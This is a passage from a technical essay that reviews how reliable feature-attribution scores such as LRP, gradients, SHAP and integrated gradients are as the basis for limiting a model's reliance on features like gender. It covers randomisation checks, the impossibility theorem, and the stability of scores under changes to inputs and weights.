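$F$ measures faithfulness, and $R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output when that feature changes. This formula penalises accurate scores. In a linear model, gradient times input gives exactly correct scores, and any change in a feature moves its score and the output by the same amount, so $R$ is 1 and the inversion score is at least 0.71 even if $F$ is perfect. The planted feature is a useful test, but the inversion score is a poor basis for choosing what to optimise.

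### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ask the more basic question of whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. They replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the scores before and after. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compare its scores with those of a network trained on the true labels.

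A failure here is serious if the score will be used in training, because the optimiser adjusts each weight according to its effect on the task loss and the penalty. If the score does not depend on a layer's weights, the penalty adds nothing to their updates, so it does not directly change how that layer uses the feature.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. If they did, the correlation between the original and new scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When only absolute values were compared, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the input, which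 contains the outline whatever the weights are.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a score reflects what the model uses, because random numbers would pass too. The outcome also varies with the task. Guided backpropagation failed on the original images but passed on Yona and Greenfeld's two-object images.

### The dispute over LRP

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several LRP rules also fail weight randomisation and explained why. Under the positive-only rule, each layer divides relevance according to a matrix of non-negative fractions. The product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can therefore change the overall size of the scores but not their proportions.

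An example with two neurons per layer shows this. Suppose each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left and right shares are 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. If it starts on the right, the final shares are 0.496 and 0.504. The starting neuron stands for the class that the scores should explain, so after three layers the shares barely depend on that class. Under the basic rule, the fractions could instead be 1.6 and −0.6. These also add up to 1, but the difference between the two sides grows 2.2-fold at each layer instead of shrinking to a fifth.

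To check this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from random relevance values and measured how closely the results lined up. They used the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the notation of the LRP-β family, where $\beta = 0$ is the positive-only rule, they found the following:

| LRP rule | Do the scores become insensitive to later layers? |
|---|---|
| Basic | No |
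| Positive-only ($\beta = 0$) | Yes, by proof and in experiments |
| $\beta = 1$ | Yes, in experiments |
| $\beta = 4$ | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic near the output, LRP-β below | Partly on VGG-16, yes on ResNet-50 |

The same argument should apply to the gamma rule when $\gamma$ is large, because it is then very close to the positive-only rule. One such setting, $\gamma = 1000$, did well in removal tests on a transformer.

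Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reply that weight randomisation is a bad way to rank methods. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods under randomisation, but clearly better in a removal test that covered the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies.

Part of their explanation is that the tests favour noisy score maps. Testers usually compare maps with the structural similarity index, which is low when two maps do not vary together, so maps of pure noise seem to react strongly to randomisation. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an unfair advantage.

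Binder, Weber and colleagues also argue that a network with random top layers is still partly the same network. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful score should stay low there. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores before and after were still correlated. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. If one of two equal-sized groups of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as the other's, then by their theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights.

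Their examples cover the gamma rule on VGG-16 and a mixture of LRP-β and the epsilon rule on ResNet-34. They accept that changing a model's weights should change its scores, and recommend randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check.

The reply weakens the evidence from randomised weights, but Sixt and colleagues also tested an unaltered network. They computed positive-only scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, and the two maps were almost identical. Neither noise nor surviving layers can explain this, because no weights had been randomised.

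Both sets of results make sense if these rules mark the parts of an image that would matter for almost any class. Most ImageNet photographs show one kind of object, so covering it lowers the predicted class's score, and the rules do well on the removal test. An importance limit also needs scores that reflect how the model uses a feature. The last layers help determine whether a chest drain counts for or against a collapsed lung, and positive-only scores largely miss this. If developers also rescale the scores so that the top feature has importance 1, as Picchiotti and Gori do, they remove the scores' overall size, which is the only thing the last layers could still affect.

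*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the output of modified backpropagation methods as a representation of the input information that the network used, rather than as a score of the inputs. If this is right, a numerical limit on that output has no clear meaning.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP and integrated gradients avoid this problem because neither uses modified backward rules. Many users also trust them because they are provably complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves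 that these properties do not make the scores informative about how the model responds to small changes in its input.

In their set-up, a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of deciding correctly when the output rises and when it stays flat. For any complete and linear method,

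$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin, with a chance of 0.5 for each, already achieves equality.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

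Two functions of a single feature illustrate the proof. The feature's current value is $x = 1$ and its baseline is 0. Function A falls from 0 at $x = 0$ to −1 at $x = 0.9$, then climbs steeply through 0 at $x = 1$ to reach 1 at $x = 1.1$. Function B rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 5 at $x = 0.9$ and then stays flat. A complete method must give A a score of $0 - 0 = 0$ and B a score of $5 - 0 = 5$, but only A responds to small changes around $x = 1$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such functions exist for every score and every local behaviour, so one cannot infer the behaviour from the score alone.

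Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at finding the features that affected the output and at identifying the direction of the effect. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

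SHAP satisfies both of the requirements in the theorem, so the theorem does not prove, as Sarpong and Commey say it does, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also does not cover every importance limit. If the change of interest is a switch of the gender code from 1 to 0, and the baseline is 0, the baseline lies inside the range of changes and the first assumption fails. In that case, SHAP gives exactly the change in output for a model that adds up separate effects.

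The theorem also does not settle the case of LRP. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule's scores add up to the prediction, but this class of models is not rich enough for the theorem to apply, because doubling the input always doubles the output. With biases, the scores are generally not complete.

The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and for a linear model all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover its behaviour. The most general approach is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change at most as fast as the feature does, and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. For a single feature, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five trials find it with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. The number of evaluations needed rises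 exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can succeed. A lender worried about gender, age and marital status together may therefore do better to score them as a group.

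### Why the tests disagree

Guided Grad-CAM roughly matched the best method on ResNet-50 in the removal test of *Restricting the Flow*, but it failed weight randomisation. Integrated gradients did no better than random in ROAR, even though they are provably complete. These results need not contradict each other, because the removal test measures how a fixed model responds to damaged inputs, ROAR measures the information available to a new model, and weight randomisation measures how much the scores depend on the weights.

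Even two removal tests can disagree if they replace the removed features with different values. Dembinsky and colleagues run their test once with the average colour and once with added noise, and treat each result as a measure of sensitivity to that particular change. They cite the VXAI framework, their group's 2026 systematic review of evaluation methods, to support the point that different measures rest on different assumptions about what makes a good explanation. In their own experiments, measured faithfulness sometimes fell even after training had improved the model's behaviour.

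Scores from different methods disagree about as much as the tests do. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Two conflicting scores can't both be good estimates of the same change in output, but both can be correct if they measure different things.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a score as faithful only for a stated set of input changes and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the observed effects of those changes to within the tolerance (agreement), and the model's training must have covered the changed inputs (validity).

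In the saturating credit model $1 - e^{-5x}$, the gradient for a male applicant was 0.034, but the real effect of switching the gender code was 0.993, so the gradient fails agreement at any tolerance below 0.96. The switch is valid because the training data include both codes. When a grey box covers a chest drain, the occlusion score agrees with the effect of the box by definition, but validity is in doubt because the model has never seen such a box. The effect may therefore reveal little about how the model uses drains.

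Madsen and colleagues work at the company Guide Labs and use the definition to promote their own language model, Steerling-8B, but their solution to the validity problem is useful beyond that model. They hide random words throughout training, so that inputs with missing words resemble the training data. This does not guarantee that the scores correctly predict the effect of every change. If $y = x_1 x_2 x_3 = 24$, removing any one input lowers the output by 24. Adding the scores of two inputs predicts that removing both lowers the output by 48, but it falls by only 24.

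### What a score must pass before training

For a limit on importance, agreement between the score and the model's actual reliance on the feature matters most, and the tolerated error must be small compared with the limit. If the limit is 0.1 and the scores can be wrong by 0.2, a model that meets the limit may still have a reliance of 0.3. Developers should therefore compare the size of the score, not only its rank, with the actual change in output when the feature is changed. The input changes should resemble the training data and be relevant to the model's purpose, such as a different gender code or a real X-ray without a drain.

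The score must depend on every layer that could use the feature. Randomising the weights can expose a complete failure to meet this requirement, and comparing scores for two classes catches problems that randomisation may miss. Planting a shortcut provides a test with a known answer, because the shortcut's score should be high in a model that demonstrably uses it and low in one that does not. Since training changes the weights, developers need to repeat these checks on models saved during training.

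No LRP rule meets these conditions for every network. The positive-only rule can fail the comparison between classes, and the basic rule can fail agreement when a feature's effect is saturated. Either may still be accurate enough in a particular model, but this has to be measured. The change in output when a gender code is switched satisfies agreement by definition, so a lender who wants to limit only that column's effect has little reason to optimise any other score.

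## Testing how far a score moves when the input changes slightly

The tests above check a score at particular inputs. An importance limit also has to hold at new inputs, most of which resemble some training example without matching it. In a neural network, two nearly identical inputs can get the same prediction but very different importance scores, so the limit can hold at one and fail at the other.

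### Slope and curvature

The input gradient is the slope of the model's output, and the slope changes wherever the function curves. For a small step $\delta$ in the input,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. With a single feature, $H$ is one number, the curvature. If the curvature is 50 and the feature moves by 0.02, the gradient changes by $50 \times 0.02 = 1$.

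The output may hardly change over the same step. The function $f(x) = 25x^2$ has a curvature of 50. Its output is 0.0025 at both $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, but its gradient changes from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ between them. With several features, changing one can also change another's score. If the entry of $H$ for age and gender is 50, moving age by 0.02 changes the gradient on gender by 1.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) adds up these changes along a path between two inputs and shows that if the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path.

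ReLU networks need separate treatment because they are piecewise linear, so the curvature is zero within each piece and the gradient jumps where pieces meet. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) replace the ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, a smooth approximation that gets closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They prove that the direction of the gradient changes by at most $\beta C d$ between two inputs with the same output, where $C$ depends on the network's weights and $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output. The bound grows without limit as softplus approaches the ReLU. The surface can also be so curved that $d$ is large for two images that look identical.

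The basic LRP rule has the same weakness, since it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. For $y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, the output at $(1, 0.99)$ is 0.01, and the basic rule gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of $-0.99$. At $(1, 1.01)$ the output and both scores are 0. The output has changed by 0.01, but the score of $x_1$ has changed by 1. Under the positive-only rule, the score of $x_1$ goes from 0.01 to 0, because a neuron with a small output has little relevance to pass down. The positive-only rule therefore removes the jump in a network of one neuron, but the experiments below show that it is not stable in a deep network.

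### Random changes and worst cases

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much scores change on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly. They scored the pixels with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that divides relevance according to how far each activation differs from its value on a reference input. They then moved every pixel up or down at random by 8, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of these pixels were the same on average. The predicted class did not change.

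This figure understates how stable the scores are for some purposes. Random changes left the overall shape of the score maps largely unchanged, so much of the turnover came from small local shifts. If a mask covers the whole background of an X-ray, scores may shift within the background without changing their total.

Ghorbani and colleagues also searched for the changes of the same size that would move the scores furthest. These moved the scores far more than random changes did, and could shift the highest scores from a truck to a cloud above it. Scores from integrated gradients were the hardest to move. In a smaller test on 100 images, the search also worked against Deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of LRP.

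Worst-case input changes can affect the scores much more than random ones because there are so many inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this with a simple model, $f(x) = q(w^\top x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. A step $\delta$ changes every feature's gradient by the same proportion, roughly $w^\top\delta \cdot q''/q'$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose all the weights are equal, their squares add up to 1, and every input moves by 0.001. Then $w^\top\delta$ is typically about 0.001 if the moves have random signs, because most of their effects cancel, but 0.388 if all the effects point the same way. A random test can therefore miss a change hundreds of times larger than any it finds. In this simple model the same step also changes the output a lot, but in deeper networks the direction that most changes the scores can be perpendicular to the one that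 most changes the prediction.

Two measures of instability are now common. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input. Max-sensitivity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, is the largest change itself. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of scores at $x$ and $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood, they are

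$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}, \qquad S(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|.$$

For the gradient of $25x^2$ with $r = 0.02$, the Lipschitz value is 50 and the max-sensitivity is 1. Near a kink, the Lipschitz value can grow without limit, because two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do. It also has the same units as the score, so it is easier to compare with an importance limit.

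Both definitions require a maximum that nobody can compute exactly for a large network, so published values are usually lower than the true ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. On a network for handwritten digits, small changes significantly affected every method they tried, including LRP with the epsilon rule, and affected LIME most. Some of LIME's instability may be sampling noise, which a tester can check for by scoring the same input twice.

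They also found that a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a dog lowered a ResNet's probability for its predicted breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but made the gradient map look very different. Tiny changes make no sense for categorical data, so they propose comparing only real records that are close together. A lender, for example, could compare pairs of similar applicants.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the most direct worst-case test of LRP in 2019, using the image network VGG-16. For LRP, they applied the positive-only rule in every layer except the first. They looked for barely visible changes to an image that would make its score map look like that of an unrelated image. They tried this on 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by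 learned patterns during the backward pass. For every method, the new maps closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

The LRP result is surprising because Sixt and colleagues found that positive-only scores barely depend on the later layers. A score can evidently depend little on much of what the model has learned and still change when the image is altered in ways nobody can see. The rule divides relevance in proportion to activations, and small changes to an image can slightly alter many activations in every layer. The curvature proof covers only gradients, though Dombrowski and colleagues think a similar result should hold for LRP.

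### Measurements on transformers and language models

The early tests used convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured max-sensitivity on 1,000 ImageNet images for 13 methods and eight networks, including the transformer ViT-B/16. Lower max-sensitivity means steadier scores.

| Score | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
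|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.770 | 2.692 |
| Gradient times input | 0.905 | 3.291 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.242 | 0.699 |
| Occlusion | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| LIME | 1.312 | 1.677 |
| AttnLRP | not applicable | 0.926 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.090 |

The plain gradient was 3.5 times as unstable on the transformer as on the convolutional network. Scores from AttnLRP, the LRP variant for transformers, moved about a third as much as the gradient. This result is encouraging for LRP, but it comes from one network, and AttnLRP has no rules for the attention mechanisms in the benchmark's other transformers.

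The numbers also come from a much weaker test than the name "max-sensitivity" implies. Nishankar and colleagues tried only three random changes per image and averaged the results over images, which can hide extreme cases. For another method, Grad-CAM++, the median over 100 images was 2.0, the mean was 18.1, and one image reached 523. They also rescaled every score map to run from 0 to 1, so the table does not show how far an unscaled score would move relative to a fixed limit.

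Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, was the most stable method in the table, but it gave all features nearly the same score. A score that was identical for every feature and every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Stability is therefore useful only in a score that has passed a faithfulness test, but the benchmark's main faithfulness measure did not distinguish between the 11 methods compared.

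Small changes are harder to define for text, because a word cannot change by 0.02. One solution is to change the numbers that represent each word inside the model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to these numbers in the language model Phi-3. The resulting inputs do not correspond to any real text, and the paper does not include LRP in its comparison.

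The alternative is to paraphrase the input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that SHAP scores shift after paraphrasing even when the predicted label stays the same. On film reviews from the SST-2 test set, its stability measure fell by 10% for the language model RoBERTa (from 0.1995 to 0.1792) and by 14% for BERT (from 0.1097 to 0.0945). The drops are modest, and a paraphrase changes the input much more than the invisible changes in the image tests do. It may also give the model different evidence.

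### When the score is right to change

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that its word rankings changed modestly under paraphrase, and attributes this to real changes in what the model depends on rather than to noise in the scores. Either explanation could be correct, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

A feature-importance score can differ between nearly identical inputs and still be faithful. Suppose a credit model outputs 0.8 for men with incomes below 2,000 and 0.5 for everyone else. Two women with incomes of 1,999 and 2,001 both get 0.5. Switching the gender code raises the output by 0.3 for the first woman and has no effect for the second. A faithful score for gender must therefore differ between them, because an identical score would be wrong about at least one.

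The ripple from the first section is the opposite case, because it changes the gradient sharply but hardly changes the effect of switching the gender code. Ghorbani and colleagues would still defend the gradient here, since they argue that it correctly measures the response to a tiny change at each input and that the network itself is fragile. This is true, but a lender who wants to limit the effect of gender needs to know how much a full switch of the code changes the output.

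Testers can separate the two cases by making the same realistic change to both inputs, such as switching the gender code or covering the same chest drain, and comparing the effects on the output. If the effects agree but the scores differ, the score is unstable. If the effects also differ, the model's reliance has changed. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for flipped and rotated images in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*. They argue that a faithful score should show when a model has switched to other evidence, and that matching score maps do not prove it still uses the same evidence.

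Part of this separation can be done within the score itself. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) studies scores that follow the output along a path from a baseline to the input and divide each change in the output among the features. A small change in the input can move these scores by altering how the output changes along the path, which a faithful score should reflect, or by altering the gradients that decide each feature's share. Myana and colleagues damp the second effect and report scores up to four orders of magnitude more stable than integrated gradients. If the damping is too strong, every feature gets nearly the same share and the score no longer distinguishes between them. They did not measure LRP.

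### Limits that fail between training examples

Suppose a developer limits the size of the gradient on age to 0.1, with age rescaled so that one unit is 50 years. At one training example the gradient is exactly 0. If the curvature is 50, the gradient reaches 0.1 once age changes by 0.002, or about five weeks. For the limit to hold within 0.02, or one year, the curvature would have to average no more than 5.

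Checking random points around each example can reveal where a limit on a feature's importance fails, but three points are too few. If the limit fails in 1% of the neighbourhood, three random points have a 3% chance of finding a failure, and 300 have a 95% chance. Testers should record the score of the feature whose importance is limited. The published measures mostly compare whole score maps, which can change a lot while that feature's score stays within its limit, or change little while the score exceeds it.

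Unstable scores can also make training less effective, because similar examples push the weights in opposite directions. For example, a model might be $f(x) = wx + \tfrac{k}{2}x^2$, where $x$ is age measured from the average, $w = 0$ and $k = 50$. Two applicants at $x = 0.01$ and $x = -0.01$ have gradients of $0.5$ and $-0.5$, so both break the limit of 0.1. The penalty for the older applicant pushes $w$ down, and the penalty for the younger one pushes it up by the same amount. The two updates cancel if the applicants are in the same batch, and they move $w$ back and forth if the applicants are in separate batches.

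Training could satisfy both by lowering $k$ to 10. But a small change in $k$ affects each penalty only 0.01 times as much as an equal change in $w$, so plain gradient descent would reduce the curvature slowly. Raising the penalty strength would not help much, since it would strengthen the useless updates to $w$ in the same proportion. Real networks have many more weights and ways to lower the penalty, so the conflict need not be this severe.

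Averaging gradients over noisy copies of each input reduces both problems. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with enough copies, the average changes at a rate of at most the largest gradient divided by twice the noise level. If no gradient exceeds 1 and the noise level is 0.1, a step of 0.02 moves the averaged score by at most 0.1. This limit applies to the model's average slope around an applicant, and Sarpong and Commey point out that being faithful to that average is a different goal from being faithful at the exact input.

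## Testing how far a score moves when the model changes

So far the model has stayed fixed while the input changed. Under an importance limit, the weights also change at every training step and whenever someone retrains or updates the model. Two networks with different weights can still give the same output for every input, in which case they rely equally on every feature and should get the same scores. But separate training runs usually produce different functions, even at the same accuracy, and so does further training of one model. If a feature's score differs between two such models, the score may be wrong for one of them, or the models may really differ in how much they rely on the feature.

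### The same function with different weights

Take these two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad g = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 2x_2).$$

If $x_1 > 2x_2 > 0$, every neuron is on. Then $g = (2x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 - 2x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, which is also the output of $f$. At $(3, 1)$ both networks output 4, and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers both outputs by 1.

The positive-only LRP rule gives scores of $(3, 1)$ for $f$. In $g$, the hidden neurons have values 5 and 1, and the output is $5 - 1 = 4$. The rule ignores the second neuron's negative contribution, so the first neuron receives all the relevance. That neuron gets 6 from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$. The rule ignores the $-1$ too, so the scores are $(4, 0)$. The basic rule keeps the negative contributions and gives the neurons relevances of 5 and $-1$, which split into $(6, -1)$ and $(-3, 2)$. These add up to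 $(3, 1)$, the same as for $f$.

Training can move from $f$ to $g$ gradually. For any $t$ from 0 to 1, the network

$$\mathrm{relu}\big((1+t)x_1 + (1-2t)x_2\big) - \mathrm{relu}\big(t x_1 - 2t x_2\big)$$

also outputs $x_1 + x_2$ in this region. It equals $f$ at $t = 0$ and $g$ at $t = 1$. At $(3, 1)$ the positive-only score of $x_2$ is 1 at $t = 0$, 0.47 at $t = 0.25$ and 0 from $t = 0.5$ onwards. If the training data lie in this region, a penalty on the score favours every step up to $t = 0.5$, and the task loss does not oppose any of them because no output changes. The restriction to one region is not essential either. Since $\mathrm{relu}(z) - \mathrm{relu}(-z) = z$, a few extra neurons make the two networks equal for all inputs while leaving the scores at $(3, 1)$ as they were.

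*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires scoring methods to satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal scores. An importance limit needs this property because a network's reliance on a feature depends only on its outputs. If two equivalent networks get different scores for a feature, at least one score misstates the reliance. The paper also warns that training can end at either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending for example on the initial weights. If their scores differ, a penalty pushes training toward the set with the lower score.

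The gradient satisfies implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on the function the model computes, so gradient times input and integrated gradients satisfy it too. SHAP and occlusion use only the model's outputs, so they satisfy it as long as the baseline stays the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP and DeepLIFT violate it.

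For the basic LRP rule, the result depends on the biases. In a ReLU network without biases the rule equals gradient times input, so it is invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues use an example with biases:

$$p = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big), \qquad q = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks $p$ and $q$ have equal outputs everywhere, and both output 1 at $(3, 1)$. If the rule leaves the bias out of its denominator, it gives scores of $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $p$ and $(2, -1)$ for $q$. A limit of 0.6 on the size of $x_2$'s score would then accept $p$ and reject $q$. If the bias keeps its own share of the relevance, both networks get $(3, -1)$. This makes the scores invariant but breaks conservation, because they add up to 2 while the output is 1.

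### Shifting the inputs

Adding 1 to the gender codes can change some scores without changing any prediction. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tests such shifts more generally by adding a constant $m$ to every input and correcting for it in the first layer. A neuron that computed $w^\top x + b$ gets the new bias $b - w^\top m$, so its value and all later values in the network stay the same.

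One test on handwritten digits subtracted 1 from every pixel, which moved the pixel range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 0]$. The network for the original images and the network for the shifted images had identical gradient maps. The maps from gradient times input, basic-rule LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all changed. Their baseline of zero represented the black background before the shift and the white strokes after it.

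Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because black shifted along with the other pixels. It failed again when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant. They also calculated a faint shift that made a cat appear in the score map of a digit. PatternAttribution, which calculates its reference point from the covariance of the data, was the only attribution method in their tests that none of these shifts affected.

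Routine preprocessing can cause such a shift in a credit table. Suppose a model adds $0.4x$ to an applicant's approval score, where $x$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. Gradient times input gives men an importance score of 0.4, which breaks a limit of 0.3. If the lender centres the column, the codes become 0.5 and $-0.5$, and the importance scores become 0.2 and $-0.2$. The model now meets the limit, although changing an applicant's code from woman to man still raises the approval score by 0.4. The plain gradient is 0.4 under both codings, but it depends on the units. If men are coded as 10 instead of 1, the gradient of the same model falls to 0.04, while gradient times input stays at 0.4.

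Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data in advance can cancel a particular shift in the inputs, but not every possible one. For a limit on a score, it matters most that the developer chooses how to code the inputs before seeing any scores and does not change the coding afterwards.

### Folding batch normalisation into neighbouring layers

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a mean from each feature, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a finished network all four numbers are fixed, so the layer only multiplies and adds. A developer can therefore fold it into the linear layer before it. If the linear layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the normalisation has mean $m$, variance $v$, scale $s$, shift $c$ and a small constant $\epsilon$ for numerical safety, the combined layer has

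$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}\,(b - m) + c .$$

This is the simplest form of canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form without changing its function. DenseNets need an extra step because a ReLU sits between their normalisation and the linear layer that follows.

Folding a normalisation layer into the linear layer before it can reverse the scores. Suppose the linear layer computes $x_1 - 3x_2$ and the normalisation multiplies the result by $-1$. At $(1, 1)$ the linear layer gives $-2$, which the normalisation turns into 2. With the layers separate, the positive-only rule passes the relevance of 2 back to the linear layer and assigns it all to $x_1$, the only input with a positive contribution there, so the scores are $(2, 0)$. The folded layer computes $-x_1 + 3x_2$, and the same rule gives $(0,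 2)$. The folded scores are more accurate here, because $x_2$ produces the positive output and $x_1$ reduces it.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* measures the effect of folding on real networks, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. It measures faithfulness by how far the output falls in a removal test that blurs image regions, so higher numbers are better.

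| Network | Epsilon and positive-only mixture: separate | Folded | LRP-β, β = 1: separate | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Folding helped most on DenseNet-121 and made no difference on ResNet-18. With $\beta = 1$ it made the scores for EfficientNet-B0 clearly worse, so developers should test it on their own network and rule. Folding also removes only one source of variation. The networks $f$ and $g$ contain no batch normalisation, so their scores would still differ.

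During training, batch normalisation usually takes its mean and variance from the current batch, so one applicant's output depends slightly on the other applicants in the batch. The folded network uses long-run averages instead, so a penalty computed on it applies to a slightly different function from the one in the task loss, unless the developer freezes the normalisation first.

### Equally accurate models from separate runs

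Two training runs that differ only in random seed start from different weights and see the examples in a different order. They can reach the same accuracy by using different features. Suppose gender and another column agree for 98 of 100 applicants. The first model may rely entirely on gender and the second entirely on the other column, yet they would make the same decision for those 98 applicants. Faithful scores for gender must then be high for the first model and zero for the second.

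The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training pools of 100 networks on each of three tabular and two image datasets. In some pools only the initial weights varied, and in others only the order of the data or the random choices of dropout, which switches off neurons during training. They then compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy, using inputs where both predicted the same class, and measured how many top-scoring features the two models shared.

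On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally reduced overlap more than changing the data order or the dropout choices. The differences between these sources were smaller on images. The pattern was similar for gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, so it is probably not specific to one score. Because occlusion measures actual changes in the output, part of the variation must come from the models themselves.

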